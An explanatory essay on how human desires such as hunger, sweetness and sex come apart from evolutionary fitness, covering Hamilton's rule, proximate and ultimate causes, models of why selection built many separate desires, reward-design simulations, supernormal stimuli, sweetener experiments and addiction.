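# How human desires come apart from the fitness they once served, and what this shows about diverging goals

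## What does it mean for a desire to come apart from fitness?

Human beings want food, sex, status and the company of others. According to evolutionary biologists, natural selection favored these desires because ancestors who felt them strongly and acted on them left, on average, more surviving descendants, who inherited the tendency. Many of the conditions have since changed. A person today can buy sugar by the kilogram, have sex for thirty years without a pregnancy, and take her ideas about how to live from people she will never meet. People still have these desires, but acting on them leads to descendants less reliably than it once did.

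Biologists, anthropologists and psychologists have argued for decades about how to describe the gap between human desires and fitness. Some authors in AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to pursue what their designers intend, also use this gap as a comparison, treating humans as a trained system that came to pursue goals other than its training objective. Much of the argument depends on the meaning of a few technical words, including "maladaptive". Conduct is maladaptive if it lowers fitness compared with an available alternative. The word carries no judgement of worth, so a life of celibate work in a hospital may be both maladaptive and admirable.

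### Fitness and inclusive fitness

The fitness of a heritable variant, such as a gene that makes people slightly fonder of sweet things, is the expected contribution of its bearers to later generations, relative to the alternatives. A healthy man of nineteen who dies under a rockfall leaves no children, but nobody can infer from his death that his inherited tendencies were bad at producing them. In *Adaptiveness and Adaptation*, the anthropologist Symons (1990) follows the biologist Alan Grafen, who defined fitness as the average number of offspring that animals of a given design will produce, rather than the number that one individual happens to have.

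Children are also not the only route by which a variant reaches later generations, because relatives carry copies of the same genes. In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out when selection will favour a tendency to help a relative at some cost to oneself. His condition, now called Hamilton's rule, is

rB > C

where C is the number of offspring the helper gives up, B is the number of extra offspring the relative gains, and r is their relatedness, roughly the chance that the relative carries a given gene of the helper's through common descent.

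Suppose that a woman helps her full sister, and as a result has one fewer child while her sister has three more. Full siblings have a relatedness of 1/2, so rB is 1.5. This is greater than C, which is 1, so selection favours the tendency to help. First cousins have a relatedness of 1/8, so if she gave the same help to a cousin, rB would be 0.375 and selection would work against it. The cousin would have to gain more than eight children for selection to favour helping.

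The rule follows from counting gene copies. If a rare gene inclines the woman to help, the child she gives up would have carried it with probability 1/2, so helping loses half a copy on average. Her sister carries the gene with probability 1/2 and, if she does, passes it to each child with probability 1/2, so each extra niece or nephew carries it with probability 1/4. Three of them add three quarters of a copy on average, which is more than the half lost, so the gene becomes more common.

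An individual's inclusive fitness is the sum of her effects on her own reproduction and her effects on the reproduction of her kin, weighted by relatedness. Her relatives' reproduction counts only to the extent that she changes it, so having forty cousins does not in itself give a woman high inclusive fitness. A childless aunt may have quite high inclusive fitness if she keeps her sister's children alive.

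### Why an animal acts, and why selection kept the tendency

The woman need not do any of this arithmetic. She may help her sister because she is fond of her. An explanation of what she does should include both her fondness, which is her motive, and Hamilton's rule, which helps explain how such fondness could have evolved.

The standard statement of the difference comes from the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr's *Cause and Effect in Biology* (1961). Mayr asked why a warbler in New Hampshire had started south on the night of 25 August, and he gave four answers that he thought were all legitimate. The bird eats insects and would starve there in winter. It has inherited a constitution that responds to the right cues, which the screech owl nesting next to it lacks. The days had grown short enough to make it ready to leave. A cold air mass had passed over that day. Mayr called the shortening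 days and the cold air proximate causes because they act on the individual bird through its physiology. He called the lack of food in winter and the inherited constitution ultimate causes because they had their effect through thousands of generations of selection.

Hunger shows the same division between what an animal wants and why it evolved to want it. A woman wants lunch because she has not eaten for six hours, her stomach has released a hormone that acts on her brain, and somebody nearby is frying onions. She has the capacity for hunger because animals that looked for food when their reserves ran low survived and bred more often than animals that did not. She can be hungry without knowing any of that history. Food is her proximate goal, the thing she wants. The evolved function of hunger is the effect on fitness that explains why selection kept it.

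Two years after Mayr's article, Niko Tinbergen, a founder of the biological study of animal behaviour, divided the field into four problems: causation, ontogeny, survival value and evolution. For hunger, causation covers the hormone and the onions. Ontogeny covers development within a lifetime, such as a child learning which things are food and when to expect them. Survival value is how eating affects the animal's chances of survival, and evolution is the history of the trait through ancestral species. Causation and ontogeny are proximate in Mayr's terms, and the other two are ultimate. Biologists can measure survival value in animals living now, but a trait's evolved function refers to its effects in the past, and the two may differ.

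Proximate and evolutionary causes influence each other. For example, where people learned to keep cattle, selection came to favour genes for digesting milk in adulthood. But explaining one kind of cause does not explain the other, and Mayr thought that many heated disputes in biology came from missing this. He also insisted that natural selection has no purposes, although a bird that avoids a predator acts purposively because it has an inherited programme for doing so.

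### Carrying out tendencies without calculating fitness

If selection has no purposes, an animal cannot inherit purposes from it. Tooby and Cosmides (1990), in *The Past Explains the Present*, build their account of human psychology on this point. An animal receives its genes at conception, and the selection that produced them took place in earlier generations, without foresight of the conditions the animal would meet. Selection happening today cannot explain present animals, because it shapes only future ones. Except by luck, an animal's behaviour suits its present surroundings only because they still resemble those of its ancestors in the ways its evolved mechanisms depend on.

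Tooby and Cosmides think people conclude that animals seek fitness because they confuse two levels. Selection looks a little like goal-seeking, since variants that raise fitness accumulate, and some mechanisms in the brain really do seek goals. Evolutionary psychologists later described organisms as "adaptation executors" and not "fitness maximisers", meaning that they act on evolved drives such as hunger rather than pursuing fitness itself.

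Other evolutionists disagreed. Austin Hughes wrote in 1987 that a biological explanation of a behaviour that is widespread today has to appeal to its contribution to inclusive fitness now. A year later, Robin Dunbar suggested that the variety of social systems within a species comes from a single rule, such as maximising the number of offspring reared to maturity. Some data seemed to fit this view. Napoleon Chagnon had reported that among the Yanomamö of the Amazon, men who had killed had more children than men of the same age who had not.

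Symons replied that a correlation of this kind does not establish what psychology produced it. Men who simply strive for whatever their society esteems would produce the same correlation wherever fierceness is esteemed. He compared Dunbar's rule to a chess program that contained only the instruction to win. His counter-example came from Robert Bailey's work among the Efe, hunter-gatherers of the Ituri Forest. About half of the men and a third of the women smoked tobacco or cannabis, both recently introduced and obviously harmful to their health. Bailey knew Efe who walked four and a half hours to a village, worked there for two hours and walked back, for a supply that lasted twelve hours. Among the men, smoking was associated with having less material wealth, and wealth with obtaining wives. Anyone who expects behaviour to maximise fitness has to find a hidden benefit in this, but Symons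 saw no reason to expect one. Smoking probably reduced the men's fitness, though he cites no figures on how many children they had.

The two camps disagreed less than the tone of their debate suggests. Neither claimed that people consciously strive for fitness, and neither denied that behaviour often serves it. They differed over how well people should adapt to new conditions. If a general mechanism for raising fitness drives human behaviour, people should adapt well. If people instead act on tendencies that suited older conditions, the results should be good where those conditions persist and haphazard elsewhere. The Efe smokers fit the second expectation better, although a single case cannot show how common such failures are.

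Symons also thought it misleading to describe maladaptive behaviour in a new environment as "off track", which bears on the phrase "come apart". A taste for sugar that leads to illness still works as it always did. It doesn't depart from the normal human design the way a six-fingered hand does, because maximising fitness was never part of that design.

### Three claims that sound like one

To say that human desires have come apart from fitness may mean that people do not aim for fitness, a claim that needs evidence about minds. It may mean that acting on some desire now lowers fitness, which has to be shown by comparing how many descendants people have when they act on the desire with how many they would have had otherwise. Or it may mean that a population is shrinking, which has to be shown with a census.

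Tooby, Cosmides and Symons hold that no animal has fitness as an aim. Even a forager whose appetites served her fitness perfectly well did not aim at it, any more than people do today. So the lack of this aim cannot be what changed when desires stopped serving reproduction, and evidence that people do not care about their genes is not evidence that they behave maladaptively.

Showing that a desire lowers fitness is harder than it looks, because it requires knowing how the same individual would have done without the desire. Symons gives the example of fever. If fever evolved to fight infection, the animals with the highest fevers may still leave the fewest offspring, because they are the sickest. Those same animals might have left even fewer without the fever. Similarly, a survey finding that people with some desire have fewer children does not by itself show that the desire is the reason.

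Contraception, adoption and IVF pull the three claims apart.

A couple who use contraception and stop at two children want sex and a family of a certain size. They usually have no view about gene frequencies. If they could have raised four children who would themselves have had families, their choice lowers their fitness. But if they are poor and a third child would have endangered the other two, stopping at two may raise their fitness. We can't conclude anything about the population from either case, since a population can grow as long as the average family more than replaces itself.

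Whether adopting an unrelated child lowers a couple's fitness depends on what they give up to do it. Relatedness (r) is close to zero, so rB is too, and any real cost C, measured in offspring forgone, breaks Hamilton's rule. An infertile couple forgo no offspring by adopting, and lose at most what they might have done for nephews and nieces. A fertile couple who adopt instead of having another child of their own lower their fitness. A grandmother who takes in her orphaned grandson may raise hers. All of them may want the same thing, a child to bring up. The fertile couple's choice means one fewer birth, but a population in which some couples choose as they do can still grow.

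With IVF, satisfying the desire for a child can again raise fitness, by a means that no ancestor had. A couple who would otherwise have stayed childless have a genetic child, which raises their fitness although that was not their aim. This is true even if their country's population is falling. If the woman carries an embryo from a donated egg, her desire for a child is just as fully satisfied, but the child is not her genetic offspring.

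### Why a large population proves little

Fitness is relative, so the existence of some eight billion people does not prove that human desires still serve it.

Suppose a population has 100 bearers of variant A and 100 of variant B, and, to keep the arithmetic simple, each person reproduces alone. Bearers of A leave an average of three surviving offspring and bearers of B leave two. After two generations there are 900 of A and 400 of B. B's numbers have quadrupled, but its share of the population has fallen from half to about 31 per cent, so selection is acting against B even as its numbers grow. If the same population instead faces hard times, with averages of 0.9 and 0.6, then 81 of A and 36 of B remain after two generations. The population has shrunk by more than two fifths, and B's share is again about 31 per cent. Selection favours A whether the population grows or shrinks, because the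 ratio between the two averages is the same.

Symons reports that John Tooby observed that people cannot have behaved too maladaptively since the invention of agriculture, given how many more of them there are now than before it. This growth shows that people on average more than replaced themselves, but not that they left as many descendants as they could have. Symons himself noted that most people in industrial societies have far fewer children than they know to be possible, since they can see couples of ordinary means raising very large families. We can't tell from a count of births whether those larger families also leave more descendants in the long run.

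### Mismatch, and values learned from others

Mismatch occurs when a trait that served fitness in past conditions no longer does so in present ones. Newly hatched sea turtles, for example, crawl towards the brightest part of the horizon. On a dark beach that is the sea, but where there are hotels, their lights are often brighter. Brightness is a proxy for the sea, meaning something that usually goes with the thing that matters.

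A mismatch can arise when only part of a species' environment has changed. Symons counts an environment as new for a species if at least one feature to which the species is adapted lies outside that feature's long-term range, even if the others are unchanged. Human eyes still work in the kind of light they evolved in, and human bodies develop under the same gravity. Anyone who claims a mismatch therefore has to name the trait and the feature that changed. Something may have disappeared from the environment or been added to it. Additions include artificial stimuli stronger than any natural one, which students of animal behaviour call supernormal.

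People learn some of their desires from others. A belief, value or practice learned this way is called a cultural variant. Learning from one's parents is called vertical transmission, and learning from anyone else, such as teachers, peers, leaders or the media, is called non-parental transmission. The route matters because genes pass only to offspring, while values can pass to anyone. If children could learn a preference for small families only from their own parents, the people who held it would have few children to teach. But a teacher with no children can pass it on to hundreds of students.

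## Why did selection build many separate desires and not one desire for fitness?

*Information, evolution and utility* (Samuelson and Swinkels, 2006) shows that someone who fully understood the causes and probabilities at work in her world would leave the most descendants by valuing descendants alone and treating food, warmth and sex only as means to having them. A liking for meals for their own sake could only draw her away from choices she had already worked out correctly. But nobody understands the world that well, and for anyone who doesn't, separate desires almost always help, largely because an individual can learn so little from fitness itself.

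### Learning from births and deaths

Suppose that a forager can eat from two kinds of bush. She survives a meal of red berries with probability 0.990 and a meal of black berries with probability 0.991. If deaths are her only evidence, the usual formula for comparing two proportions gives the number of meals of each kind that she needs to observe:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.990 × 0.010 + 0.991 × 0.009) / 0.001²

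The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting the real difference. The comparison takes nearly 150,000 meals of each kind, and about 2,800 meals in total would be fatal. The forager can expect to die after about a hundred meals of red berries. But if the red berries taste bitter, she has a warning at the first bite.

Births are no easier to learn from, because they come late and rarely. Samuelson and Swinkels cite an estimate that a random sexual encounter leads to a successful birth about 2 per cent of the time. In a stable population, a couple raises two children on average. A woman who judged her choices by how many grandchildren she had would wait decades to find out, and by then she could not tell which of many thousands of choices had affected the number.

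*Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior* (Robson and Robalino, 2025) works through a small example. Option A yields two offspring with probability 2/3 and one with probability 1/3, and option B reverses these probabilities. An individual who doesn't know this tries each option once, commits to whichever gave more, and tosses a coin if they tie. A wins the trial with probability 4/9 and ties with probability 4/9, so she commits to A with probability 4/9 + 2/9 = 2/3. One time in three, she settles on the worse option. An individual born with a taste for A never makes this mistake and can expect 5/3 offspring, against 14/9 for the one who experiments.

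That taste comes from her ancestors, whose lives and deaths amount to a far larger trial than she could run herself. Suppose that each person faces the berry choice once in a lifetime and reproduces alone, and that a heritable liking for black berries starts in one person in a hundred. If the population is large enough that chance doesn't outweigh so small an advantage, 99 in a hundred will have the liking after about 9,100 generations. The process is extremely slow, but no one has to understand anything, and the descendants need only a preference.

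### Tests that stand in for selection

The psychologist Donald Campbell called preferences of this kind vicarious selectors (Heylighen, 2026, *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*). A vicarious selector is an internal test that does roughly the job of natural selection by rejecting a bad option before it can kill the animal. An animal that spits out a bitter berry within a second loses only a mouthful of food. Without the test, the poison might have killed the animal, and its tendency to eat such berries would have died with it.

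Such a test is a proxy that responds to bitterness rather than harm, so an animal that relies on it will reject some harmless berries and eat some poisonous ones. Selection keeps the test as long as animals with it leave more descendants than those without it. An animal also needs several of these tests, because the threats it faces have little in common. The taste of a berry doesn't show whether the animal is short of water or too cold.

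A desire also lets individuals use information that only they can find out. Selection can build in a liking for ripe fruit because fruit has long been nourishing, but it cannot build in the location of this year's fruit. In *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, Rayo and Robson (2012) attribute people's desire for food to this division of information. They argue that people could do without such desires if they were born knowing all the lasting facts that bear on fitness, since they could then simply want offspring, or if they were automatons with a fixed response to every circumstance. Rayo and Robson think neither describes human beings. For instance, nobody is born knowing that the match between her immune system and her partner's affects the health of their children, but there is some evidence that people find the smell of compatible partners pleasant.

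Samuelson and Swinkels argue that selection built in tastes rather than knowledge because mutation can easily produce small changes in a taste. Some people like carrots slightly more than others do, and selection can act on that difference however complicated the path from eating carrots to having surviving children. Inborn knowledge of how vitamin A affects the body, and how those effects influence reproduction, would require a great many changes to the brain that fit together. Samuelson and Swinkels note that a summary of current knowledge about nutrition would run to thousands of pages and would probably still guide people less well than their tastes do.

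Their model makes the point exact. An animal can accept an option, such as a meal, or refuse it. It goes on to reproduce with probability p if it accepts and q if it refuses. It has imperfect signs of both, and it turns them into estimates by a single rule that cannot suit every situation. Let the value it places on reproducing be 1 and the value it places on eating as such be y. It eats if

y + δ > 0

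where δ is its estimate of p − q. The value of y that gives the highest fitness satisfies

E[p − q | δ = −y] = 0

This means the animal should switch between eating and refusing exactly where the two are, on average, equally good. If its beliefs are already correct at that point, the best y is zero and it needs no appetite.

In one example, p is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and the animal reads it perfectly. The true q is always 1/3, but the animal's reading of it is random noise spread evenly between 0 and 1, so on average the animal overestimates how safe refusing is. The best y is 1/3. An animal without appetite reproduces half the time, and the appetite raises this to about 52 per cent. An animal that knew q would manage about 56 per cent, so the appetite makes up for only part of the loss caused by bad information.

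The strength of a desire therefore need not match the importance of its object. It depends on how wrong the animal would otherwise be in the cases where it hesitates. Samuelson and Swinkels suggest that this is why people can't stop themselves from blinking for more than a few seconds, since they are unlikely ever to have a good reason to think that not blinking is wise.

### The best reward for a limited learner

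Samuelson and Swinkels give their animal a single decision. Real animals learn over a lifetime, and computer scientists have a framework for studying this, reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions, receives a number after each one and adjusts its behaviour to collect more. The rule that produces the numbers is the reward function. Researchers usually take it as given, but Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, asked which reward function evolution should be expected to favour. Their answer was

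r* = arg max E[F(h)]

Here h is the whole history of one agent's life in one environment as it learns from a reward function r, and F(h) is the fitness the agent achieved. E is the average over many environments and over the chance events in each life. The optimal reward function r* is the one whose learners have the highest average fitness, and it need not resemble F. A reward for fitness itself is one of the candidates, so r* yields average fitness at least as high as that reward does, and possibly higher.

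To test this, they built a simulation called Hungry-Thirsty. An agent lives for 75,000 time steps on a grid of 36 squares, divided by barriers into four rooms. One corner always has food and another always has water, and these locations are fixed within a life but vary between lives. Eating relieves hunger for one step, and each step without hunger adds one to fitness. Drinking adds nothing to fitness, but the agent cannot eat while thirsty, and after a drink thirst returns with a probability of one in ten at each step. To do well, the agent has to go back and forth between food and water.

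The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which assigned a number to the four combinations of hunger and thirst. Fitness depended only on hunger, yet many of these functions produced fitter agents than the best reward based on hunger alone. The best of all gave −0.05 when the agent was hungry and thirsty, −0.01 when it was hungry but not thirsty, 0.5 when it was neither, and 1.0 when it was thirsty but not hungry. The agent was nearly always hungry, and when it was, thirst lowered its reward by 0.04. Fitness was highest at that penalty and fell quickly when the penalty was larger or smaller. Some reward functions rewarded relieving thirst so strongly that the agent was seldom thirsty but ate too little.

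A reward for fitness did worse because the agent had limited time to learn. Under such a reward, drinking itself earns nothing. The reward comes only after the agent has crossed the grid and eaten, and the learning algorithm passes that value back towards the water gradually, over many journeys. A penalty for thirst makes drinking worthwhile immediately. The agent still has to learn where the water is, which makes sense because the location changes from life to life, while the need for water does not.

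The simplest fitness reward, which was positive for eating and zero for everything else, did very badly. The researchers suspect that it encouraged too little exploration. When ordinary steps earn a negative reward, actions the agent hasn't tried look better than those it has.

The experiment showed that a separate desire for water can be worth having, but not that evolution would arrive at one. The researchers had decided in advance that rewards could depend on thirst, and they searched the possibilities exhaustively instead of relying on mutation and selection.

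In another simulation, the same method produced something like curiosity. Food appeared inside boxes, but only in the second half of the agent's life. The best reward function made opening a box slightly less unpleasant than going hungry in front of a closed one. Agents with this reward played with the boxes for 10,000 steps without any immediate benefit, which prepared them to get the food when it appeared.

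*Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, a later paper by Singh, Lewis, Jonathan Sorg and colleagues, describes a more extreme case. A simulated bird looks for worms at the ends of three corridors and can see a worm only when standing on it. Each time it eats one, another appears in a different corridor. Over a life of 10,000 steps, a bird rewarded only for eating got 1.09 worms on average, while a bird that moved at random got 60.5. The best reward function gave some weight to eating and far more to doing things the bird had not done recently. Birds with this reward function averaged 408.7 worms. The bird rewarded only for eating failed because it planned on the false assumption that worms return to where it last found them. The bird with the best reward function made the same assumption, but its reward for novelty kept it moving.

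Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, found that the added taste for novelty helped only when the bird's planning was limited. They varied how far ahead it could plan, this time in a version where it could always see the worm. Getting to a worm took at most eight steps of foresight. A bird that planned ahead by fewer steps did better with the taste for novelty, sometimes as well as a bird that wanted only worms and planned two steps further. At eight steps, wanting only worms was as good as anything else. A bird with no foresight acted at random whatever its reward.

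### The missing desire for grandchildren

Many people want grandchildren and are devoted to the ones they have, but few would give up sleep, friends and comfort to have as many as possible, and hardly anyone wants a hundred. Yet one might expect humans to have a strong desire for descendants alongside their other desires. They understand descent and can plan much further than eight steps, so the case for separate desires should be weaker for them than for other animals.

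The models above do less to explain this than they first appear to. In Samuelson and Swinkels's model the animal values reproducing as well as eating. Rayo and Robson derive a utility function, the rule by which an individual ranks outcomes, of the form

U = y + α(x, s)

where y now stands for offspring, x for the individual's actions and s for the lasting facts that selection has had time to act on. Offspring keep their full weight, and α is a correction for what the individual doesn't know. A person with this utility function would sacrifice some expected offspring for more food, but she would still care about offspring a great deal. Rayo and Robson do point out that this way of writing the function is not the only one. Because the number of offspring itself depends on actions and circumstances, desires about actions and circumstances could produce the same behaviour without offspring appearing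 as a separate item. The models therefore permit the human pattern of desires, but they do not predict it.

One suggestion is that the concept of fitness came too late. Selection can favour a desire only if some people have it, act on it and leave more descendants as a result. No one could have wanted inclusive fitness before the idea existed, and Hamilton published it in 1964. This seems enough to explain why selection did not build a desire for inclusive fitness, but it explains much less well why selection did not build a desire for grandchildren, whom people could see and count long before anyone had heard of a gene. Nobody knows when people began to plan across two generations. But if a desire for grandchildren had given a 1 per cent advantage, the arithmetic of the berries implies that it would have spread from one person in a hundred to nearly everyone in about 900 generations, or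 some 23,000 years. The suggestion therefore works for grandchildren only if people began such planning more recently than that, or if the advantage was small.

A desire for grandchildren may well have given little advantage, because people who wanted sex, grew attached to their babies and cared what became of their children would have had grandchildren anyway. Samuelson and Swinkels make a similar point about courtship: an individual who likes sex and knows what leads to it needs no separate desire to court. This is plausible for a world without reliable contraception. Testing it directly would require knowing whether ancestors who cared more about grandchildren left more of them, and there is no record of what those ancestors wanted.

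Another explanation is that genes cannot easily attach a desire to a learned concept. Genes can build a receptor that responds to bitter molecules and connect it to a reflex. But each person learns the concept of a grandchild through experience and language, so it has no fixed place in the brain where genes could attach a desire. Samuelson and Swinkels's argument about vitamin A lends this some support, though it concerns inborn knowledge, not desires for things people learn about later. This difficulty can't be a complete barrier, since people seem to crave status, which is hardly easier to detect than a grandchild. Selection might also have used cues, such as the sight of one's own daughter nursing a baby. I would expect a desire built this way to resemble ordinary grandparental affection, which responds to the children who are there and not to their number.

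The last possible explanation is that someone who explicitly calculated how to leave descendants would be easy to mislead. Models and simulations support this, though the support does not come from studies of people. Someone who ate only because she believed that eating led to grandchildren might stop if a respected elder persuaded her that fasting did. After many good years, she might also reason that famine was no longer a danger and that she need not eat while food was available. Samuelson and Swinkels use the famine example because no individual lives long enough to learn how often famines return. Hunger would prompt her to eat whatever she concluded. The simulated bird that ate only one worm in its life shows how badly an agent can do when all its behaviour depends on one goal, even the right one, and a false belief.

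This is a better explanation of why a desire for descendants did not replace the other desires than of why it was not added to them. A woman who wanted grandchildren and also felt hunger would still eat. But if her desire for grandchildren were strong enough to override hunger, a mistaken belief about how to get them could lead her to ignore her hunger. A moderate desire carries much less of that risk, and it is roughly what many people have.

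## How does a motivation lose its link to the need behind it?

People cannot detect many of the things their bodies need, so their desires respond to proxies such as a taste, a smell or the acidity of the blood. The link between a proxy and a need can fail within one lifetime, without any change in a person's genes. Experiments on rats, mice and birds show several ways this happens. They also show that some desires follow the body's needs much more closely than others.

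### Needs that an animal cannot feel

Someone who holds her breath soon feels a desperate need for air. She needs oxygen, but the feeling comes mostly from carbon dioxide, which builds up in her blood and makes it more acidic. Sensors in the brainstem respond to the acidity. The body also has oxygen sensors in the arteries of the neck, but they have little effect until oxygen has fallen a long way. When they make a person breathe faster, she also breathes out more carbon dioxide, which weakens the urge to breathe.

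The urge to breathe comes mainly from rising carbon dioxide, not falling oxygen. This worked well for most of our ancestors, because an animal with a blocked windpipe runs short of oxygen and accumulates carbon dioxide at the same time. When an aircraft loses cabin pressure, the pilot runs short of oxygen but still breathes out carbon dioxide, so she may feel no lack of air. At 25,000 feet she has roughly three to five minutes before she can no longer act usefully, and she may feel cheerful during that time. Air forces put pilots in low-pressure chambers to teach them to recognise their own early symptoms, such as tingling fingers. Swimmers run a similar risk if they take many deep breaths before a dive. The deep breaths lower carbon dioxide far more than they raise oxygen, so a swimmer may faint under water before she feels the need to surface.

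Rats seem unable to detect thiamine, or vitamin B1. In the 1960s the psychologist Paul Rozin studied rats that had fallen ill on food without it. They eagerly ate any new food he offered, and at first they preferred it even when the thiamine was in the old food, which suggests they were not craving the vitamin itself. They also spilled the old food from the dish, as rats do with food that tastes of quinine, and kept avoiding it after they had recovered. They had learned to dislike the food that made them ill, and this usually led them to a better diet.

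An animal can get by in this way if it has other foods to try and at least one contains the vitamin. People who depend on a single staple may not have other foods to try. Beriberi, the disease caused by a lack of thiamine, became common in parts of Asia in the nineteenth century among people who lived largely on machine-milled white rice. Milling strips off the layer that holds most of the thiamine, but the rice still tastes good.

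### Cues that come without the benefit

An animal may also detect a cue correctly when the thing it used to indicate is absent. Tinbergen's experiments on birds provided the classic examples of supernormal, or exaggerated, stimuli. He and his students gave nesting birds plaster eggs of various sizes and markings. Small songbirds whose own eggs were pale blue with grey dapples preferred to sit on a bright blue dummy with black polka dots, even though it was so large that they kept sliding off. Herring gull chicks, which peck at a red spot on the parent's bill to get food, pecked more at a red knitting needle with three white bands than at an accurate model of a gull's head.

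The likely explanation is that selection acted only on choices birds faced. If larger eggs tend to hold healthier chicks, a bird that favours the larger of two eggs does well. No songbird ever laid an egg the size of the dummy, so birds whose preference had no upper limit were at no disadvantage.

A supernormal stimulus may do an animal no harm. A chick that pecks at a needle for a minute, for example, loses very little. Biologists call it an evolutionary trap when a change in the surroundings leads an animal to prefer an option that lowers its fitness. In 1983 the entomologists Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz reported such a trap in the Australian jewel beetle *Julodimorpha bakewelli*. Males tried to mate with discarded beer bottles, which were brown and had small glass bumps, rather like the wing cases of a very large female. A male on a bottle cannot father offspring, and he may miss a female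 nearby. Measuring how much fitness the males lose would require counting matings with and without bottles.

The exaggerated cue can also come from another species. Reed warblers work hard to feed a cuckoo chick in their nest because its begging calls resemble those of a whole brood of their own young. While a beer bottle attracts beetles by accident, selection shaped the cuckoo's calls, because cuckoos whose calls got them more food survived more often. There may be a limit to this exaggeration. In a mathematical model of parasites like cuckoos, hosts did best to accept an exaggerated signal only below a certain strength, and to treat a stronger one as a sign of a parasite.

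### Sweetness and sugar

Artificial sweeteners look like the human version of the beer bottle, because they taste sweet but supply few or no calories. An animal that judged food by taste alone would keep drinking them and get almost no energy, but mice judge food by more than taste.

*Food Reward in the Absence of Taste Receptor Signaling* (de Araujo, Oliveira-Maia and colleagues, 2008) describes an experiment on mice that lacked a protein taste cells need to signal sweetness. At first the mice showed no preference for sugar water over plain water. After the researchers alternated the two for six days, the mice drank much more of the sugar water. The same training with sucralose, a calorie-free sweetener, had no such effect. Sugar also raised dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in motivation, in a part of the brain that usually responds to tasty food.

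The mice were short of food and water throughout, according to Scientific American's *Why Calories Taste Delicious*, and well-fed mice might respond less. Eddy, Eschle and colleagues (2011) note in *A Conditioned Aversion Study of Sucrose and SC45647 Taste in TRPM5 Knockout Mice* that earlier studies disagreed about whether such mice lose all or only part of their sense of sweetness. Any remaining sense of sweetness is unlikely to explain the result, though, because sucralose is sweet too.

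Tan, Sisti and colleagues (2020), in *The Gut-Brain Axis Mediates Sugar Preference*, gave normal mice a choice between glucose and an artificial sweetener, at strengths that made them about equally attractive. The mice drank both at similar rates at first, but within 48 hours they drank almost entirely from the glucose bottle. Mice without sweet taste receptors made the same switch. The researchers traced the effect to nerve cells that run from the gut to the brainstem and respond to glucose but hardly at all to the sweetener. When they silenced the brainstem cells that receive this signal, the mice still preferred either sweet drink to water, but they no longer learned to prefer sugar to sweetener.

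Mice have a second test, in the gut, that corrects the first one on the tongue, but this test is also a proxy. De Araujo and colleagues concluded that their mice were responding to calories. They had used ordinary sugar, though, and each molecule of it is half glucose, so their experiment could not separate the effect of calories from that of glucose. Tan and colleagues tried a substance that closely resembles glucose but that the body cannot use as fuel, and five mice came to prefer it to the sweetener just as strongly. Fructose, which does supply energy, did not create a preference. A mouse could therefore starve while following both its tongue and its gut.

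Sweetness loses some of its pull if no energy follows, even without the sugar bottle for comparison. Beeler, McCutcheon and Cao (2012), in *Taste uncoupled from nutrition fails to sustain the reinforcing properties of food*, report that taste alone made animals prefer a food and eat more of it but, unlike sugar, did not lead them to work harder and harder for it.

Whether sweeteners upset human appetite is less clear. Researchers at Purdue University proposed that animals learn to treat sweetness as a sign that energy is coming. If so, a diet high in sweetener would make the sign less reliable, and animals might overeat. *Effects of Saccharin Consumption on Operant Responding for Sugar Reward* describes several experiments on rats that support this. But the systematic review *Does low-energy sweetener consumption affect energy intake and body weight?* found no significant effect on weight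 across 16 studies in which rats could drink a saccharin solution as well as water for two or three weeks. When researchers mixed saccharin into wet food at a concentration of 0.2 per cent, the rats ate more and gained weight faster in four studies out of five. They may have liked the food better, since adding sugar or fat had similar effects. Andersen, Kjølbæk and colleagues (2026), in *Acute and Prolonged Effects of Sweeteners and Sweetness Enhancers on Postprandial Appetite Sensations*, still describe the evidence that sweeteners impair appetite control as unclear.

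Drinking a calorie-free sweetener is not obviously maladaptive. The drink lacks the energy that made a liking for sweetness useful, but a person who already eats more than enough may lose nothing by that. Real sugar may be worse for her. Tan and colleagues put the average American's sugar consumption at under 10 pounds a year in the 1800s and over 100 pounds today. Sugar's sweetness still correctly indicates that food contains energy, but most of the people eating that much sugar are not short of energy.

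### Attachments that outlast their payoff

An animal that learns to do something for a reward may keep doing it after it stops wanting the reward. In 1982 the psychologist Christopher Adams trained rats to press a lever for sugar pellets. He then let them eat some pellets and injected them with lithium chloride, which causes nausea, until they rejected the pellets. Psychologists call this step devaluation. He then gave them the lever again, but without any pellets, so that pressing could not teach them anything new. Rats that had earned 100 pellets during training now pressed less. Rats that had earned 500 also refused to eat the pellets, but they pressed about as much as rats for which the pellets had not been paired with nausea.

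Psychologists call a response that survives devaluation in this way a habit. A habit means an animal doesn't have to work out each time what an action will bring, and it does no harm as long as the reward stays good. The rats that had earned 500 pellets kept making a response that had suited them when the pellets were still good.

However, long training does not always produce habits. In many experiments, animals work less for food they value less, as the rats did in *Ghrelin's effects on food motivation in rats are not limited to palatable foods*. The effect of long training on habits has been hard to reproduce in people. Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported in 2018 that they tried five times to create habits through extra training and failed each time.

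Habit is a poor description of addiction in people like the Efe smokers, who deliberately walked four and a half hours to a village for tobacco, even though addiction can look like a very strong habit. *What is the role of dopamine in reward* (Berridge and Robinson, 1998) offers another account, which separates "wanting" a reward from "liking" it. The words are in quotation marks because they refer to brain processes that need not be conscious. "Liking" is the pleasure a reward gives. Researchers can measure it in a rat by putting sugar water in its mouth and filming its face, since rats stick out their tongues at tastes they enjoy and gape at tastes they find disgusting. "Wanting", also called incentive salience, is the pull of a reward or a sign of it, which makes the animal notice it and move towards it.

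Wanting a reward and enjoying it usually go together, but Berridge and Robinson found that they could remove the wanting without removing the enjoyment. They destroyed nearly all the dopamine in the relevant parts of rats' brains. The rats stopped eating and would have starved without tube feeding, yet their faces showed the normal signs of pleasure when sugar water touched their tongues. Berridge and Robinson concluded that dopamine is needed for "wanting" but not for pleasure.

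In their theory of addiction, the opposite happens. Repeated use of a drug makes the "wanting" system more sensitive, so that the sight of a lighter or a familiar street corner sets off a strong craving. Pleasure does not increase to match and may fade. Berridge and Aldridge describe the result using four kinds of utility, borrowed from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and others. A smoker may remember her last cigarette as unpleasant (low remembered utility), expect little from the next one (low predicted utility) and get little from it when she smokes it (low experienced utility). But when someone lights up beside her, she can still be strongly drawn to choose the cigarette (high decision utility).

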